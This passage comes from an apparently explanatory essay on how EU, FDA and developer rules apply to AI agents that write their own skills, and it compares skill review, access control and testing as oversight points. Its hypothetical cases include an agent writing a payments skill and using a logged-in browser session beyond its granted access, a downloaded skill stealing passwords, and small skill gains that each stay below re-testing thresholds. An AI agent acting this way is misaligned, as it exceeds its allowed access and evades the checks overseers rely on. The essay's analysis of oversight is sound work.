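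The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that writes itself a better procedure. A provider could therefore try to plan for self-written skills, for example by stating that the agent may learn new document layouts and that its error rate must stay below 2 per cent for every group of applicants. But Schnurr stresses that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a skill that took the agent into a new kind of work would fall outside the plan.

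These rules don't apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date can continue without an assessment until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious whether an agent writing itself a skill counts as such a change. If it doesn't, an agent released before the deadline could become more capable for years without an assessment under these rules.

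The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits a device that the manufacturer retrains on new scans every year, but it suits an agent that writes its own skills much less well, because nobody can list those skills in advance. A manufacturer could perhaps define a narrow type of skill and the test that each one has to pass.

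### One skill at a time

An agent that adds one small skill after another would set off few of these rules.

| Rule | What sets it off | An agent that adds one skill at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Six months of accumulated improvements | The date triggers a test, but of the model as Anthropic sets it up |
| EU rule on modified models | A significant change to the model itself | Skills leave the model alone |
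| EU rule on high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A single large step may count; small ones may not |
| FDA plans | A significant change outside the plan | The first significant skill outside the plan, if the manufacturer notices |

Developers' frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, so tests under them wouldn't detect that an agent had become good at handling expenses. Developers also can't test a private library of 200 skills on a customer's computers.

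The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify general-purpose models. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, such a company takes on a model provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, gives the threshold in the Commission's guidelines as a third of the computation used in training. Writing a skill involves no training, so an agent could gain 20 points on a benchmark from its skill library without approaching the threshold.

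The rule on high-risk systems is more relevant, because it covers the whole system. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the system-level changes that may affect risk, including external tools, agent scaffolding (another name for the harness) and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. In his example, a retailer uses an AI system to rank applicants for shop jobs, then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the first assessment of the system didn't cover them.

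An agent could reach the same point gradually. It might learn to read CVs in other languages in March, summarise video interviews in June, and compare applicants with current staff in September. The September skill looks like a change of purpose, so it could require a new assessment on its own. The March skill probably wouldn't, although it might change the agent's accuracy for some groups of applicants.

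It is also unclear who is responsible. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. This rule fits a retailer that decides to add a feature, but if the agent wrote the skill during a background review, nobody at the retailer made a decision, and the staff may not know the skill exists. Schnurr raises a similar difficulty about general-purpose agents that start doing high-risk work on their own, and he notes that these agents usually have no original assessment to compare the changed version against.

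The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up work among AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft treats several linked systems as one if their combined output serves a high-risk purpose. By the same reasoning, a regulator could look at 20 small skills together. Under the draft, human involvement also doesn't change whether a system is high-risk, so a retailer that approved every skill by hand would still have to comply.

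To catch gradual growth, Schnurr proposes periodic checks on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though he thinks regulators should weigh this against the extra work for companies. Testing the total gain is statistically easier than testing each update. Suppose an agent adds 12 skills in a year, each raising its success rate by two points. If the company re-tests only when a single skill adds at least five points, it never re-tests, and the agent ends the year 24 points better. Measuring each gain to within two points takes about 4,800 test runs at each of 13 stages, or about 62,000 runs, which cost about $5,600 at nine cents each. Measuring the whole year's gain to within six points takes about 1,060 runs and costs about $95.

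Even a well-controlled update can have effects outside the product that changed. Schnurr describes a hospital with four connected AI systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. The first vendor updates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and the new ratings are more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tuned to the old ratings, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An agent whose skills feed into one another could have the same problem, and testing only the changed skill wouldn't reveal it.

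Certificates could supplement this oversight without replacing it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent acts, so that other developers know what to expect. Because the essay separates autonomy from capability, an agent could gain many more skills and keep its certificate, as long as it consulted people as often as before.

### Three places for a person's decision

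A person could approve or reject each skill, each grant of access, or each measured rise in capability. The table shows how each option would apply to six cases.

| Case | Deciding on each skill | Deciding on each grant of access | Deciding on each measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A downloaded skill steals passwords | Catches it if the reviewer reads closely | Limits what the skill can reach and send | Misses it |
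| The agent writes a payments skill but has no bank login | Sees it only with write approval | Prevents payment | Shows a rise if the test uses a practice bank |
| The agent writes the same skill and the browser is logged in | Sees it only with write approval | Catches it if somebody counts the open session as access | Catches it if anyone tests payments |
| Twelve skills add two points each | Each looks harmless | Misses them | Catches the total at the next test |
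| The agent gives better advice on breaking into networks | May catch the skill behind it | Misses it, because advice needs no login | Catches it if the tests cover the subject |
| A new model makes better use of old skills | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it at the next test |

Controlling access is the most reliable of the three when an agent would do harm by acting, because people decide on access in advance and don't have to predict what the agent will learn. It is the least reliable when the harm lies in what the agent tells its user, since an agent needs only a chat window to explain how to get into somebody else's network. Testing is the best of the three for that kind of ability, but it has the serious drawback that the agent already has the ability by the time a test detects it. If an office tests every three months, a skill written the day after one test can be in use for nearly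 three months before the next.

Reviewing skills, deciding access requests and running tests also take different amounts of time. Suppose one agent drafts a skill every working day, asks for a new connection once a month, and goes through four rounds of tests a year. At half an hour each, reviewing 250 skills takes 125 hours a year and deciding 12 access requests takes six. Preparing and reading the tests takes about 16 hours, at half a day per round. A manager with 30 hours a year could decide every access request and run all the tests, and would have about eight hours left to review the 16 skills that most deserve a close reading.

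A test result is useful only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a test shows that the expenses agent can now pay people through the clerk's browser. Deleting the skill may not help for long, because the agent can probably write it again. Moving the agent to a browser that has never been logged in to the bank would stop the payments that day.
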